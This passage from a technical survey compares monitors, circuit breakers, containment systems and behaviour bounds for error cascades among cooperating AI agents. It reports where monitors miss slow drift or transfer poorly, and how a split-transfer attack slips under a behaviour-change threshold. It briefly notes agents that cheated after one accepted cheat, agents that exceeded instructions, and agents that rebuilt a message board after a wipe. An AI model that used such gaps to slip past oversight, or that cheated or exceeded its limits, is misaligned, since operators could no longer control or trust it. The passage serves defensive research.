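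Venkatesh and colleagues argue that any fixed window is a poor compromise. A short one misses slow cascades, because a few turns contain too little evidence, and a long one reacts late to fast cascades. The judges bear out only half of this, since the ten-turn judge was better than the five-turn judge at early detection as well. The better evidence comes from versions of CASPIAN itself with different persistence windows, averaged over all the frameworks:

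| Persistence window | Attacks detected at a 5% false-positive rate | Attacks detected within five turns |
|---|---|---|
| 3 turns | 74.1% | 72.1% |
| 5 turns | 76.7% | 70.7% |
| 10 turns | 77.3% | 65.4% |
| Adaptive | 79.0% | 74.3% |

Longer fixed windows caught more attacks but caught fewer of them early, as the argument predicts. On each measure, the adaptive window beat the best fixed window by only about 2 percentage points. The choice of signal made a much bigger difference. With the adaptive window but only the agents' messages as input, CASPIAN detected 61.2% of attacks, about 18 points fewer than with all four channels. This is a strong argument for improving the signal before the threshold.

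CASPIAN also identifies the agent where the trouble started, which would help an operator decide what to stop. It was right in 73% to 86% of successful attacks, depending on the framework and the collection of tests.

### Whether CASPIAN needs calibration, and whether the attacks were novel

Venkatesh and colleagues say CASPIAN needs no attack templates, no harmless runs for calibration and no training in advance. But someone still had to choose its constants, including the threshold of 0.5 for influence over several channels, the rule that WATCH must hold for half the window, and the rate at which the moving averages forget. The researchers tried five channel thresholds on the same data they used for the main results, and 0.5 gave the highest detection rate.

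The 86.8% figure depends even more directly on calibration. To obtain it, the researchers scored each complete run by its strongest sign of a cascade, then set a threshold that 5% of the harmless runs exceeded. A company would need a collection of harmless runs to do the same. The 79.2% figure for early detection comes from the turn-by-turn alarm, for which they report no false-positive rate. WATCH counts any rise, however small, so ordinary fluctuations could trip this alarm more than 5% of the time.

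The sample of harmless runs is also small. AutoGen had 169, so a 5% rate is about 8 runs, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 9%.

The researchers didn't set aside a family of attacks to test how CASPIAN handles a novel cascade. CASPIAN doesn't train on attacks, so in one sense every attack is new to it, and its fairly steady results across three kinds of attack are encouraging. But its designers could have adjusted it with these attacks in mind, and they leave to future work both new kinds of interaction and attackers who try to evade it.

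The harmful runs were also all attacks, whereas the pump company's wrong date was an honest mistake. The workers would follow a correct date just as closely, so CASPIAN would measure the same influence in both cases.

### 17 true alarms and 499 false ones

In the test, about three scenarios in four contained an attack. In a working company cascades are presumably rare, and this makes a 5% false-positive rate much worse than it sounds. Suppose 20 runs in 10,000 contain a cascade, and CASPIAN performs as it did on AutoGen:

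- It detects 86.8% of the 20 cascades, which gives about 17 true alarms.
- It wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,980 runs, which gives 499 false alarms.

Only about one in 30 of CASPIAN's alarms is real. If each alarm takes 15 minutes to investigate, staff spend about 125 hours on false alarms to find 17 cascades. The five-turn judge would find 11 cascades with the same number of false alarms. CASPIAN is clearly better, but neither is accurate enough to halt agents automatically.

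The false-positive rate would have to be about 0.17% for half the alarms to be real. Researchers would need roughly 1,700 harmless runs with no false alarms to be reasonably sure the rate was that low.

A second check on the flagged runs would reduce false alarms but miss more cascades. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) measured a model judge that caught 55% of failures and wrongly flagged 5% of healthy cases. If it reviewed all 516 alarms, and its mistakes were unrelated to CASPIAN's, about 10 true alarms and 26 false ones would remain. Staff could handle 36 alarms, but about half of the 20 cascades would be missed.

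### Baselines that move with the system

A detector can also learn what is normal for a particular system. The simplest way is to compare today's reading with a moving average of recent days' readings.

A conformal threshold is set by ranking scores from healthy runs. With 99 such scores, a company might set the threshold at the fifth highest. If the next healthy run is like the others, it has a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold. This controls false trips but doesn't guarantee how many cascades the detector will catch.

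A change-point test adds up small departures from normal until the total is too large to ignore:

new total = old total + today's departure − an allowance (but never below 0)

Suppose an ordinary threshold trips at a departure of 3, and a fault causes a steady departure of 0.8. The threshold never trips. A change-point test with an allowance of 0.5 adds 0.3 to its total at each step, so the total passes a limit of 4 at the fourteenth step.

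Dubey built a monitor of this kind and tested it on 2,823 runs, mostly by single agents. It learned only from healthy runs and caught many planted faults, such as agents repeating themselves in a loop. But it needs time to accumulate evidence, and in a collection of runs from another project, 61% of failures ended within three steps of their start. With a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms, the monitor caught 4.8% of the failures there, no better than flagging 5% of runs at random.

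The monitor also transferred poorly between language models. After calibration on one model, it gave false alarms in 75% of healthy runs by another model doing the same tasks. Recalibration on the new model largely restored its accuracy, so a company that updated its agents' model would need a fresh set of healthy runs before it could trust the monitor again. Without recalibration, the monitor's ranking was also no better than chance on a small set of naturally occurring failures. It may therefore perform poorly on novel cascades, which also occur naturally.

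A baseline that updates itself avoids the work of recalibration, but it also shifts with slow drift, which then looks normal. Suppose the pump company orders 20,000 euros' worth of parts on an average day, and an alarm goes off if a day's orders exceed the average of the previous 30 days by 50%. The agents pick up one another's habit of ordering a little extra, and orders grow by 1% a day. Each day's total is only about 16% above the 30-day average, so the alarm never goes off, even though spending doubles in 70 days. The company's fixed limit of 50,000 euros a day trips after about three months.

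The fixed limit is slow, but it stops this cascade, which the adaptive alarm would never do. The two work well together, with the adaptive alarm catching sudden changes and the fixed limit serving as a ceiling. As the business grows, somebody has to confirm that the growth is genuine and raise the ceiling.

CASPIAN may have a similar weakness, because it measures only how much a sender helps explain the receiver's behaviour beyond what the receiver's own past explains. Once the scheduling worker has used the wrong date for twenty turns, its own past largely explains why it does so again. The measured influence would fall, even though the error is just as widespread.

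### A threshold that learns from its mistakes

*Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, April 2026) proposes RiskGate, which adapts its threshold. RiskGate compares the mix of an agent's recent tool calls and transaction outcomes with a reference mix, and blocks actions if the two differ too much. A learning algorithm picks the threshold from seven or eight candidates, based on how earlier decisions turned out.

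The algorithm often learns how a decision turned out only after an investigation, which can take hours to months. The pump company's cascade takes a few minutes, so this feedback could help only with the next cascade.

The scoring is a more serious problem. The algorithm gains 1.5 points for a correct alarm and 0.5 for correctly letting something pass, and loses 1 point for a missed problem and 2 for a false alarm. It therefore penalises false alarms twice as heavily as misses, although Marín and Chaudhary present this as cautious. Applied to the 10,000 runs above, a threshold that produced 17 true alarms and 499 false ones would score about 3,770 points, and one that never tripped would score 4,970. RiskGate scores individual actions rather than whole runs, so the exact figures would differ, but when problems are this rare the scoring strongly favours the loosest threshold available.

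RiskGate has some protection against bad learning. A separate controller can tighten the limits but never loosen them, so an attacker can't use it to loosen them, though a person has to step in if they become too strict. If a measure of instability in the learning exceeds 3.0, which is itself a fixed threshold, RiskGate returns to conservative fixed thresholds.

Marín and Chaudhary review 11 published cases of agent failure and argue that RiskGate's coverage would be high for two, partial for eight and low for one. They report no measured detection or false-positive rates. The case with low coverage is agents acting together, which is the most important of the 11 for cascades. Coverage is low there because RiskGate monitors each agent separately.

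In one worked example, an attacker makes five transfers of $4,800 to the same account, each just below the $5,000 that would require a second approval. The measure of changed behaviour reaches about 0.002, far below its threshold of 0.085. A fixed rule blocks the fifth transfer because it prohibits three or more such transfers that together exceed the limit. This works because splitting payments is a well-known kind of fraud that someone had already written a rule for.

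### Checking the content instead of the behaviour

Dubey also tried a much simpler safeguard, which recomputes the total in an agent's answer from the tool results the agent received. It has no threshold and needs no training. It caught 60% of failures and gave no false alarms in 63 healthy runs. On the same runs, the change-point monitor caught 54% of failures and gave false alarms in 17% of the healthy ones. A repeat of the simpler test with 64 more healthy runs again produced no false alarms. With only 127 healthy runs in total, the true false-positive rate could still be about 2.4%, or some 235 false alarms in 9,980 runs.

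A check like this works whatever path an error takes, because it looks only at the result. But somebody has to decide which facts to check, and the tool results have to be right. *Maat* gives the example of an invented explanation, which can be false and still pass because it breaks no written rule. The pump company could compare every date in its plan with the supplier's email, but the program would have to know that this supplier writes the day before the month.

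## Containment trials: what is stopped after the alarm and what is lost

Even a correct alarm may not end a cascade, because stopping the agent that made the error does not stop the agents that have already read it, as with the pump company's wrong date.

Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026), in *AIRLOCK*, measured this problem in a smart-home service with three agents. A planner writes a schedule for the devices once, at the start. An assistant reads it, answers a user request every two seconds and sometimes switches a desk lamp. An independent automation agent runs two other devices and never reads the schedule. The researchers put a wrong entry in the schedule and raised the alarm 15 seconds after the assistant started work. By then the assistant had typically sent 7 wrong lamp commands, and another 13 were still to come, the first 7.6 seconds after the alarm.

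In seven other test workflows, a late alarm typically came when the error had reached about half of the tasks it would eventually reach. Of the 76 harmful actions that could still be prevented at that point, agents had issued only 1. Cancelling every queued action would have missed the other 75, because they would come from work that had not yet started. To prevent those, an operator has to know which agents have read the bad output.

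### How Airlock traces an error

Airlock is a control system for agents that run on several computers. A supervising program on each computer holds the agents' credentials and handles all their messages and outside actions.

1. **Narrow the permissions.** When one agent delegates to another, the new task gets only the permissions that the parent task and the receiving agent have in common. If the parent task may order motors and screws, and the purchasing worker may order motors and paint, the new task may order only motors.
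2. **Record who read what.** The supervisors log every message, file and use of shared memory. A coordinator combines the logs into a provenance graph.
3. **Trace forward from the flagged item.** An agent is tainted if it has read the item, or has read the output of an agent that was already tainted. Output that the scheduling worker produced before it opened the plan stays clean.
4. **Quarantine.** By default, Airlock pauses all tainted work, blocks it from sending anything out, and holds its outputs and pending actions.
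5. **Or make a minimum cut.** A more selective mode looks for the cheapest set of switches that separates tainted work from every protected action. It starts with broader temporary holds, and releases those it doesn't need once every computer has confirmed that the cut is in place.

Tracing doesn't depend on what the error is, so it is well suited to novel cascades, provided they move through channels the supervisors record. However, Airlock also counts agents as tainted when they read the error but rejected it. In a trial with three coding agents revising a document, 3 pieces of outdated text led Airlock to mark 11 of the 22 entries on a shared board as tainted.

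### A minimum cut by hand

Suppose two harmful actions are pending at the pump company. The motor order could go out in 2 seconds, and the wrong timetable takes effect in 10. Both still need the reviewer's approval. The loss from a switch is the number of healthy jobs it interrupts.

| Switch | What it blocks | Cost | Time to take effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the permission to order motors | The order | 1 | 3 seconds |
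| Pause the purchasing worker | The order | 4 | 0.4 seconds |
| Hold the new timetable | The timetable | 1 | 0.4 seconds |
| Pause the reviewer | Both | 6 | 0.4 seconds |

The cut has to block both actions. Withdrawing the permission and holding the timetable would cost only 1 + 1 = 2, but the order could go out a second before the permission disappeared. Airlock therefore counts a switch against an action only if:

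time to take effect + 0.05 seconds for planning < time until the action

The permission switch doesn't count because 3.05 is more than 2. The remaining options with the lowest totals are to pause the purchasing worker and hold the timetable, for 4 + 1 = 5, or to pause the reviewer, for 6. Airlock would choose the first. If the order could not go out for another 5 seconds, the cut with a total of 2 would be valid again.

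Airlock's minimum cut depends on estimates of how much healthy work would be lost, and those estimates were poor. Their rank correlation with the healthy computing work actually lost in the runs was just 0.13. For example, Airlock assumed that withdrawing an idle agent's credentials would lose almost no work, even if that agent had work planned for later. Wrong estimates can make the cut stop more healthy work than necessary, but they don't let harmful actions through.

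### The smart-home trial

Zhan and colleagues tried each response five times with the late alarm, and five times with an early one that came before the assistant had read the schedule. These are the averages per run, counted from the alarm:

| Response | Late alarm: wrong lamp commands | Late alarm: wrong answers | Late alarm: automation commands | Early alarm: wrong lamp commands | Early alarm: correct answers |
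|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 33 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| Reject the planner's output | 13 | 33 | 10 | 0 | 45 |
| Stop the planner's team | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Block all devices | 0 | 33 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Airlock, full quarantine | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Airlock, minimum cut | 0 | 32.6 | 10 | 0 | 9 |

After the late alarm, rejecting the planner's output was no better than doing nothing. Blocking all devices protected the lamp but also stopped the healthy automation. Both versions of Airlock let no wrong lamp command through and kept the automation running.

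Stopping the planner's team did just as well, though. It shut down the assistant, but so did the quarantine, and by then the assistant had no correct answers left to give. The minimum cut kept the assistant running, but almost everything it told users was wrong. Zhan and colleagues had classed its replies as outputs that needed no protection. That may be acceptable for chat about a desk lamp, but the pump company wouldn't want an agent to keep telling staff that the motors arrive in June. None of the containment responses could restore correct answers, because the wrong entry was already in the assistant's memory, which none of them repairs.

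With the early alarm, the simple filter was the best response. It blocked the schedule in time in all five runs, so all 45 answers were correct. Each version of Airlock blocked it in time in only one of five runs, so it averaged 9 correct answers.

### The wider evaluation

The evaluation consisted of 1,832 runs on test computers, 161 runs of a meeting-room application with language models, and 24,266 simulation records. The main comparison used 54 runs of seven-agent workflows. A run counted as contained if no tainted action reached a protected target after the alarm.

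| Response | Runs contained, of 54 | Healthy work kept (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the source's output | 3 | 100% |
| Stop the source's team | 15 | 99% |
| Stop everything downstream in the plan | 54 | 38% |
| Block all protected actions | 54 | 65% |
| Airlock, full quarantine | 54 | 83% |
| Airlock, minimum cut | 54 | 100% |

Most of Airlock's advantage seems to come from tracing. A simpler version, which quarantined tainted outputs and actions without pausing any agents, also contained all 54 runs and kept 94% of the work. In matched runs, the minimum cut kept only about 4 percentage points more work than the quarantine, a difference that could be due to chance. The minimum cut did much better only in ten runs where tainted agents kept starting new tasks and taking actions nobody had asked for. In those runs it kept all the healthy work, while the quarantine kept 54%.

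The agents in these comparisons were scripts that followed fixed plans, but in the meeting-room application, language models prepared three rooms and a lobby from a calendar with one corrupted booking. Every model that read the booking acted on it. After the alarm, both versions of Airlock blocked all the wrong lamp commands and announcements. When the root planner had read the error, the quarantine left all six of the users' questions unanswered, while the minimum cut let the assistant answer five of them correctly.

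These results depend on several assumptions:

- **An alarm names the source of the error.** In 36 further runs, the alarm named only a later symptom, and Airlock started from there. It contained 27 of the runs. It failed in all 9 runs of a workflow in which the planner's error had spread to several branches, because it traced only one of them.
- **Every outside action goes through a supervisor.** If the purchasing worker has an email account that the supervisors don't control, Airlock can't hold an order sent from it.
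- **Agents don't adapt to evade the controls.** The trials covered faulty agents and agents that exceeded their instructions, but none that studied Airlock and looked for gaps.
- **The coordinator keeps up with the logs.** In a test with 63 agents it did not, and Airlock contained only 1 of 22 runs. With the agents spread over 63 simulated sites, the coordinator typically ran 52 to 91 seconds behind. It never wrongly reported that an error was contained, but many harmful actions went through before it knew about them.

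### Stop commands in ordinary agent software

Most agent software gives operators much cruder controls. Zhan and colleagues ran the same workflows on A2A, Google's system for communication between agents. Cancelling only the faulty agent contained the error in 12 of 42 runs. Cancelling every agent contained it in all 42 but lost all the healthy work that was at risk.

The LangGraph framework can return to a saved state from before the fault and run everything again. This contained the fault in all 18 runs that used it, but it repeated 111 tasks and 25 outside actions. At the pump company, repeating a morning's work could place the same orders twice.

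A stop command may also be only a request. Under the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, the receiver of a cancellation "is not obligated to actually stop the work". In Microsoft's Semantic Kernel, agents that have already received a message keep processing it after a cancellation.

Even a program that really has stopped may have left work that can still run. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) lists remote subtasks, queued and scheduled jobs, and credentials passed to others. If the purchasing worker had scheduled the motor order for the evening, the order could still go out after the worker stopped. Under the paper's standard, a stop is complete only when everything that relied on the withdrawn authority has ended, is on record as completed before the cut-off, or has a separate authority of its own.

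### Checking claims before anyone reads them

*From Spark to Fire* describes a defence that checks every message before the next agent reads it, so it doesn't need a separate alarm.

1. A language model splits the message into single claims.
2. A smaller model compares each claim with a record of claims already confirmed. It labels the claim confirmed if it follows from the record, contradicted if it conflicts with it, and unknown otherwise.
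3. What happens to an unknown claim depends on the setting. The fast setting forwards it with a warning. The balanced setting verifies it if it comes from a central agent, such as one that summarises or decides. The strict setting verifies every unknown claim against outside evidence.
4. If a claim is contradicted or turns out to be false, the layer holds the message and returns it to its author with the evidence and a request to rewrite it. After a fixed number of attempts, it removes any claim that is still false and forwards any that is still unknown with a high-risk label.

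The researchers planted false claims in three frameworks, one for each topology. Some were stated plainly, while others were disguised as company policy or an urgent security fix. The token counts and times below are averages over runs that produced a usable, uninfected result.

| Defence | Uninfected | Uninfected and usable | Tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection (agents review their own output) | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
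| Claim tracking, fast | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Claim tracking, balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Claim tracking, strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |
| AGrail (checks whole messages) | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
| Control-flow guard (checks hand-overs between agents) | 76% | 16% | 13,323 | 65 |

AGrail and the control-flow guard avoided infection mostly by preventing the agents from producing anything usable. Claim tracking, by contrast, can remove one sentence and let the rest of the message through.

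The fast setting is probably the best compromise, since the strict one used 2.7 times as many tokens for a gain of 5 percentage points. The fast setting may also use fewer tokens per usable result than self-reflection, about 24,000 compared with about 40,000, assuming failed runs use about as many tokens as successful ones. But it was much weaker on LangGraph, where it prevented infection in only 58% of runs when the false claim was presented as company policy.

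When the researchers removed blocking from the strict setting, the share of uninfected runs fell to 3.1%, barely above the 2.2% with no defence. The layer still split and checked the claims, using about 35,000 tokens a run, but nothing enforced its verdicts. This is strong evidence that detection without blocking does very little to stop this kind of spread.

Zhan and colleagues say they modelled their "reject the source" response on this work. Their response contained the failure in only 3 of their 54 runs, but that isn't a fair test of claim tracking, because their version blocked one agent's output after an alarm, while the original screens every message from the start.

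Claim tracking would have more trouble with the pump company's wrong date. The date is new, so nothing in the record contradicts it, and the fast setting would forward it with a warning. The strict setting would catch it only if the verifier could consult the supplier's email. If the verifier confirmed 5 June by mistake, the layer's rules would require it to block a later message that gave the correct date.

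### Graded responses

A sudden halt can do damage of its own. Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *MI9*, give the example of a trading agent that stops halfway through a transaction and leaves the bank exposed to losses it had meant to hedge. Their framework therefore has four milder levels and keeps termination for critical violations that the milder levels can't control:

- **Monitoring:** the agent continues, but people have to approve high-risk decisions.
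- **Planning limits:** the agent may finish its current task but not start new plans.
- **Tool restriction:** the agent loses certain tools or gets read-only versions of them.
- **Isolation:** the agent continues in a controlled environment in which its tools return simulated replies.

A milder level isn't always safer. Planning limits would let the purchasing worker finish its current task, which is the duplicate order. Tool restriction would stop the order and leave the worker free to do other things. In isolation, the worker would receive a simulated order confirmation and might tell the other agents about it, so the company would have to isolate the worker's messages as well. Slowing the agents down, the mildest response in the proposal by Tomašev and colleagues, works against a retry storm, but a single wrong order does the same damage a minute later.

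The tests of MI9 are weak evidence for graded responses because none of them compared a graded response with an immediate halt. They also used 1,033 synthetic scenarios, and language models wrote both the scenarios and the logs and then scored the results. MI9 detected 99.8% of violations but blocked an average of only 57.8% of attempts. The two monitoring set-ups it was compared with blocked 11.6% and 2.0%.

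*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes a simpler scheme for banks. If an agent's stated reasoning drifts past a threshold, the agent keeps working while a person reviews it. If the drift exceeds 1.5 times the threshold, or the review takes too long, the system quarantines the agent and blocks every agent that depends on it, directly or indirectly. In a simulation with 17 agents, when a trade-execution agent failed, the system blocked its 6 dependants and left the other 10 running.

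This rule follows declared dependencies, so it can stop agents that never read the bad output and can miss agents that received it through an undeclared channel. The similar rule in the Airlock trials, which stopped everything downstream in the plan, preserved only 38% of the healthy work.

### Who decides on restarting

In the *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), the program that raises an alarm only marks the agent as "under review". A separate coordinator then compares the alarm with other signals and decides whether to quarantine the agent, restrict it or return it to normal. This prevents one faulty detector from halting agents by itself, but a cascade can continue while the coordinator decides.

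Narayanan and Nagaraj require a quarantined agent to pass a full set of behavioural tests before it returns. This suits cases where the agent itself has changed, such as through a new model version. Like a software breaker's trial call, however, the tests would not find a wrong date in a shared plan, so a restart check has to cover the shared records too. Even that may not be enough if the conditions that allowed the cascade remain. In July 2026, OpenAI halted a test and wiped a store that its agents had turned into a message board, but Zhan and colleagues note that newly started agents built another board within two days.

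Tracing complicates repairs because an agent that opens a tainted document to correct it becomes tainted too. In the trial with coding agents, Airlock recalculated its containment 23 times while agents repaired the document. Somebody has to declare the corrected version clean, and Zhan and colleagues suggest adding an explicit step for this. At the pump company, a person could approve the new plan after comparing it with the supplier's email.

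The law gives little guidance on restarting. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping, and none fully explains when operation may resume. A failed California bill would have required companion chatbots to stop replying after a user's second credible expression of crisis within 72 hours, and to resume only after a human moderator had reviewed the case.

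Perez's example of a well-ordered restart is Anthropic's restoration of two models it had withdrawn in June 2026 after a US government order. The company first trained a filter against the security bypass that the government had cited, then restored access in stages. The pump company could also restart in stages. The scheduling worker could resume first, because staff can correct a timetable, and the purchasing worker could get its permissions back once somebody had checked the date.

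### How far containment makes up for a poor threshold

Selective containment helps most when a threshold trips too often. Suppose an undetected cascade costs the pump company 38,000 euros, halting all four agents costs 2,000 each time, and holding one order for a check costs 20. If either response would stop the cascade, the full halt pays for itself when more than one alarm in 19 is real (38,000 ÷ 2,000 = 19), and holding the order does so when more than one in 1,900 is real. In the earlier example, about one in 30 of CASPIAN's alarms was real, which is enough to justify holding an order but not a full halt.

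Containment helps much less when the alarm is late. In the smart-home trial, the assistant had sent 7 of its 20 wrong lamp commands before the late alarm, so even a perfect response could prevent only 13. With the early alarm, the crude filter prevented all 20 and kept every answer correct, a better result than any response achieved after the late alarm. If a cascade does its damage in a single action, such as the motor order, an alarm after that action is too late to prevent any of it.

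If no alarm goes off, tracing, quarantine and the minimum cut never start. Only Airlock's behaviour bounds (its narrowed permissions and quotas) still apply.

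## Proved limits on what agents can do, whatever the cascade

A circuit breaker's threshold applies to a symptom, such as errors or unusual spending, so the breaker can stop a cascade only after detecting it. A behaviour bound limits the action itself, whether or not a cascade has been detected. Suppose the pump company's purchasing system holds any order above 20,000 euros until a person approves it. The duplicate order for 38,000 euros would then wait for approval, even though all four agents accept the wrong date. It would also wait if it came from a poisoned memory or from a bad habit that the purchasing worker had copied.

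The same figure can be a circuit-breaker threshold or a bound. If a breaker trips when a day's orders reach 50,000 euros, the company is treating high spending as a sign that something is wrong. If the purchasing system instead refuses any order that would take the day's total past 50,000 euros, the figure is a bound, and it applies even when nothing is wrong.

Somebody has to choose both the threshold and the bound in advance, and a new kind of cascade can defeat them in different ways. A threshold fails if the cascade doesn't change the signal being measured, while a bound fails if the harm comes from actions it permits or takes a route it doesn't cover. For example, if the motors cost 9 euros each, the duplicate order would come to 18,000 euros and go through. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) defines this kind of failure as an action that the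 receiving system accepts as valid but the agent's owner did not intend.

Even when a bound fails in this way, it still caps the loss, here at 50,000 euros a day.

### Authority that shrinks with each delegation

Agents often delegate work to other agents, which may delegate parts of it again. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) proves that under certain rules, a delegate's blast radius (everything it could reach or damage) is never larger than its delegator's.

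In this scheme, a gateway outside the language model checks every tool call. Each resource has a score from 0 to 1, which is higher if damage to it would spread widely, be hard to undo or expose sensitive data. Each agent has a ceiling and a running total of the scores already used. A resource is within an agent's blast radius if the agent has permission to use it and its score fits within the remaining budget (the ceiling minus the running total). The gateway enforces three rules:

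- A delegate receives only permissions that its delegator also has. (Airlock narrows permissions in the same way.)
- A delegate's ceiling is no higher than its delegator's.
- A delegate's running total is at least as high as its delegator's.

Any resource within the delegate's blast radius is also within the delegator's. The delegate has permission to use the resource, so the delegator does too. The delegator's ceiling is at least as high and its running total no higher, so its remaining budget is at least as large and the resource also fits within it. The same argument applies to each further delegation, so the result holds for a chain of any length, whatever went wrong.

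Suppose the planner delegates to the purchasing worker, which delegates to a helper that compares prices. The planner starts with a ceiling of 1, and each delegation cuts the ceiling to 70% of the previous one, which is Muruaga's default. The planner has already changed a calendar entry, at a score of 0.14. All three agents have the same permissions, so only their budgets differ. The scores are Muruaga's examples:

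| Agent | Ceiling | Used | Remaining | Within reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.86 | Calendar entry (0.14), shared document (0.40), customer record (0.72), outside email (0.78) |
| Purchasing worker | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.56 | Calendar entry, shared document |
| Helper | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.35 | Calendar entry |

None of the three can use a production database, at 0.88. If the purchasing worker now edits the shared document, the running total for the worker and the helper rises to 0.54, which is above the helper's ceiling, so the helper can't use anything more.

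The theorem applies only if the running totals stay current. If the planner sends an outside email, its remaining budget falls to 0.08, but a worker that still had the old total would have 0.56 left, more than its delegator.

The theorem also covers only what a delegate does with its own permissions. The helper can't send an email, but it can report a false price to the planner, which can send one. When an error spreads because agents accept what other agents report, the damage is limited by the blast radius of the most powerful agent that accepts it. At the pump company, the error starts with the planner, at the top of the chain, so narrowing the authority of the agents below it helps only if the limits block the order itself.

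Muruaga ran 99 test scenarios with two to eight delegations, and all gave the expected result. No proof-checking program has verified the theorem, but the argument is simple enough to check by hand.

### Contracts for behaviour

*Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) limits how an agent behaves as well as what it may use. A contract contains preconditions for starting, invariants that must hold throughout, governance rules such as those on tools and spending, and recovery steps. An agent may never break a hard rule, but it may break a soft one if it recovers soon enough.

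The standard has three numbers, (p, δ, k). With probability at least p, the agent never breaks a hard rule. Also with probability at least p, whenever its compliance with the soft rules falls more than δ below full compliance, it recovers within k steps.

Bhardwaj also proves a limit on drift, a score for how far an agent's behaviour has moved from what the contract expects. Drift grows at rate α, and recovery removes a fraction γ of it per unit of time. The two balance when α = γ × drift, so average drift settles at α/γ. If α is 0.02 and γ is 0.1, average drift settles at 0.2.

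This result is of limited use against a novel cascade. It assumes two constant rates, and a cascade could change either. The score combines broken rules with changes in the agent's mix of actions, and the wrong date would affect neither. The drift limit therefore has the same weakness as a threshold on a symptom.

In 1,980 test sessions with seven models, compliance with even the hard rules ranged from 88% to 100%. A rule guarantees a limit on an agent's behaviour only if software blocks the actions that would break it.

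### Five agents at 95%

Suppose a job needs five agents, each of which meets its contract in 95 of 100 runs, and the hand-overs between them always work. The first version of the framework multiplies the probabilities to get 0.95⁵, or 77%, which assumes that the agents fail independently. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) does not assume this.

Without that assumption, the answer could be anywhere from 75% to 95%. Each agent fails in 5 runs. If no two agents ever fail in the same run, 25 runs fail and 75 succeed. If all five always fail together, only 5 runs fail. The paper's general bound for m agents gives the same range:

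sum of the success rates − (m − 1) ≤ chance that all succeed ≤ lowest success rate

Here the left side is 4.75 − 4 = 0.75 and the right side is 0.95. If the left side is negative, the lower limit is 0. The lower limit soon becomes useless as agents are added. For 20 agents at 95%, it is 0, while multiplying the probabilities gives 36%.

When every agent has to succeed, assuming that agents fail independently is usually cautious, because agents that share a model tend to fail together and so spoil fewer runs. This assumption is unsafe when one agent is supposed to catch another's mistakes. A worker and a reviewer that each fail in 5% of runs will fail in the same run only 0.25% of the time if their failures are independent, but 5% of the time if they always fail together.

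Bhardwaj and colleagues measured this in 18,000 runs of two-agent hand-overs. When both agents ran the same Mistral model, both failed in 90% of the runs where at least one failed. With that much overlap, the worker and reviewer would fail together in about 4.7% of runs, 19 times the rate expected if their failures were independent, though the overlap may differ for agents that fail this rarely. Using a different model for the second agent reduced the link between failures, but using one from a different company gave no clear further benefit.

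They replace the independence assumption with measurements. An operator records how often each agent succeeds and how often pairs and trios of agents succeed together. A program then computes the lowest chance that all the agents succeed, across every pattern of joint success that fits these figures, allowing for sampling error. In one set of four-agent data, adding the figures for trios raised this guaranteed minimum from 25% to 41%.

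The guarantee holds only for the tasks, model versions and topology that were measured. It is useful for judging everyday reliability, but it may well not cover a novel cascade.

### How many steps to allow

A step limit is one of the simplest behaviour bounds, and Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, gives a formula for choosing it. At each step a run may end in harm, end in some other way or continue. Harm here means an effect outside what the operator has allowed. The formula uses these quantities:

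- **e**, the harm hazard, is the chance that a run still in progress ends in harm at the next step.
- **h**, the total hazard, is the chance that it ends at the next step for any reason, including success, a safe stop, a halt by a monitor or harm.
- **ε** is the highest acceptable chance of harm over the whole run.
- **K** is the maximum number of steps.

If the hazards stay constant, the chance of harm within K steps is:

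F(K) = (e ÷ h) × [1 − (1 − h)^K]

The expression in square brackets is the chance that the run has ended by step K, and e ÷ h is the share of endings that are harmful. Setting F(K) equal to ε and solving for K gives the largest acceptable limit:

K_max = ln(1 − ε × h ÷ e) ÷ ln(1 − h), rounded down

Suppose the harm hazard (e) is 0.0001 per step, the total hazard (h) is 0.01 per step and the tolerance (ε) is 0.5%. Then ε × h ÷ e = 0.5, and ln(0.5) ÷ ln(0.99) = 68.97, so the agent may take 68 steps. A 69th step would bring the chance of harm just above 0.5%. With a tolerance of 1% or more, no limit is needed, because at most 1% of runs end in harm, however long they last.

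The result is very sensitive to the harm hazard. In this table, the chance that a step ends the run harmlessly stays the same:

| Harm hazard per step | Chance of harm within 68 steps | Limit for a 0.5% tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.5% | 68 steps |
| 0.0002 | 1.0% | 28 steps |
| 0.001 | 4.8% | 5 steps |

A novel cascade could easily raise the hazard mid-run. Vaid's agents, for example, became far more likely to cheat after seeing a single accepted cheat. The hazards may also depend on the limit itself if agents know how many steps they have left, so an estimate made under one limit may not be valid under another. Bouke reviewed 102 safety evaluations of agents and found that none reported everything needed to estimate the hazards, so for now a figure such as 0.0001 is mostly a guess.

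The formula also covers only one agent. If 20 agents each have a 0.5% chance of causing harm and act independently, the chance that at least one does is about 10%. If their failures depend on one another in an unknown way, that chance could be anywhere from 0.5% to 10%.

Bouke splits the harm hazard into two factors, e = a × b, where a is the chance that the agent attempts something outside its limits and b is the chance that the attempt succeeds. If a purchasing system reliably refuses large orders, then b is zero for those orders, and so is the chance of harm from them, however often the agents try. Nobody has to estimate a or choose a step limit to prevent that harm.

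### Harm that nobody can undo

Nagaraj and Lee (2026) argue in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* that when harm is irreversible, only measures in place beforehand can lower the worst case, not monitoring or intervention. They work at the US Federal Reserve but write in a personal capacity.

Their argument needs three premises:

1. Nobody can reverse the harm.
2. No review can intercept the harmful action before it takes effect.
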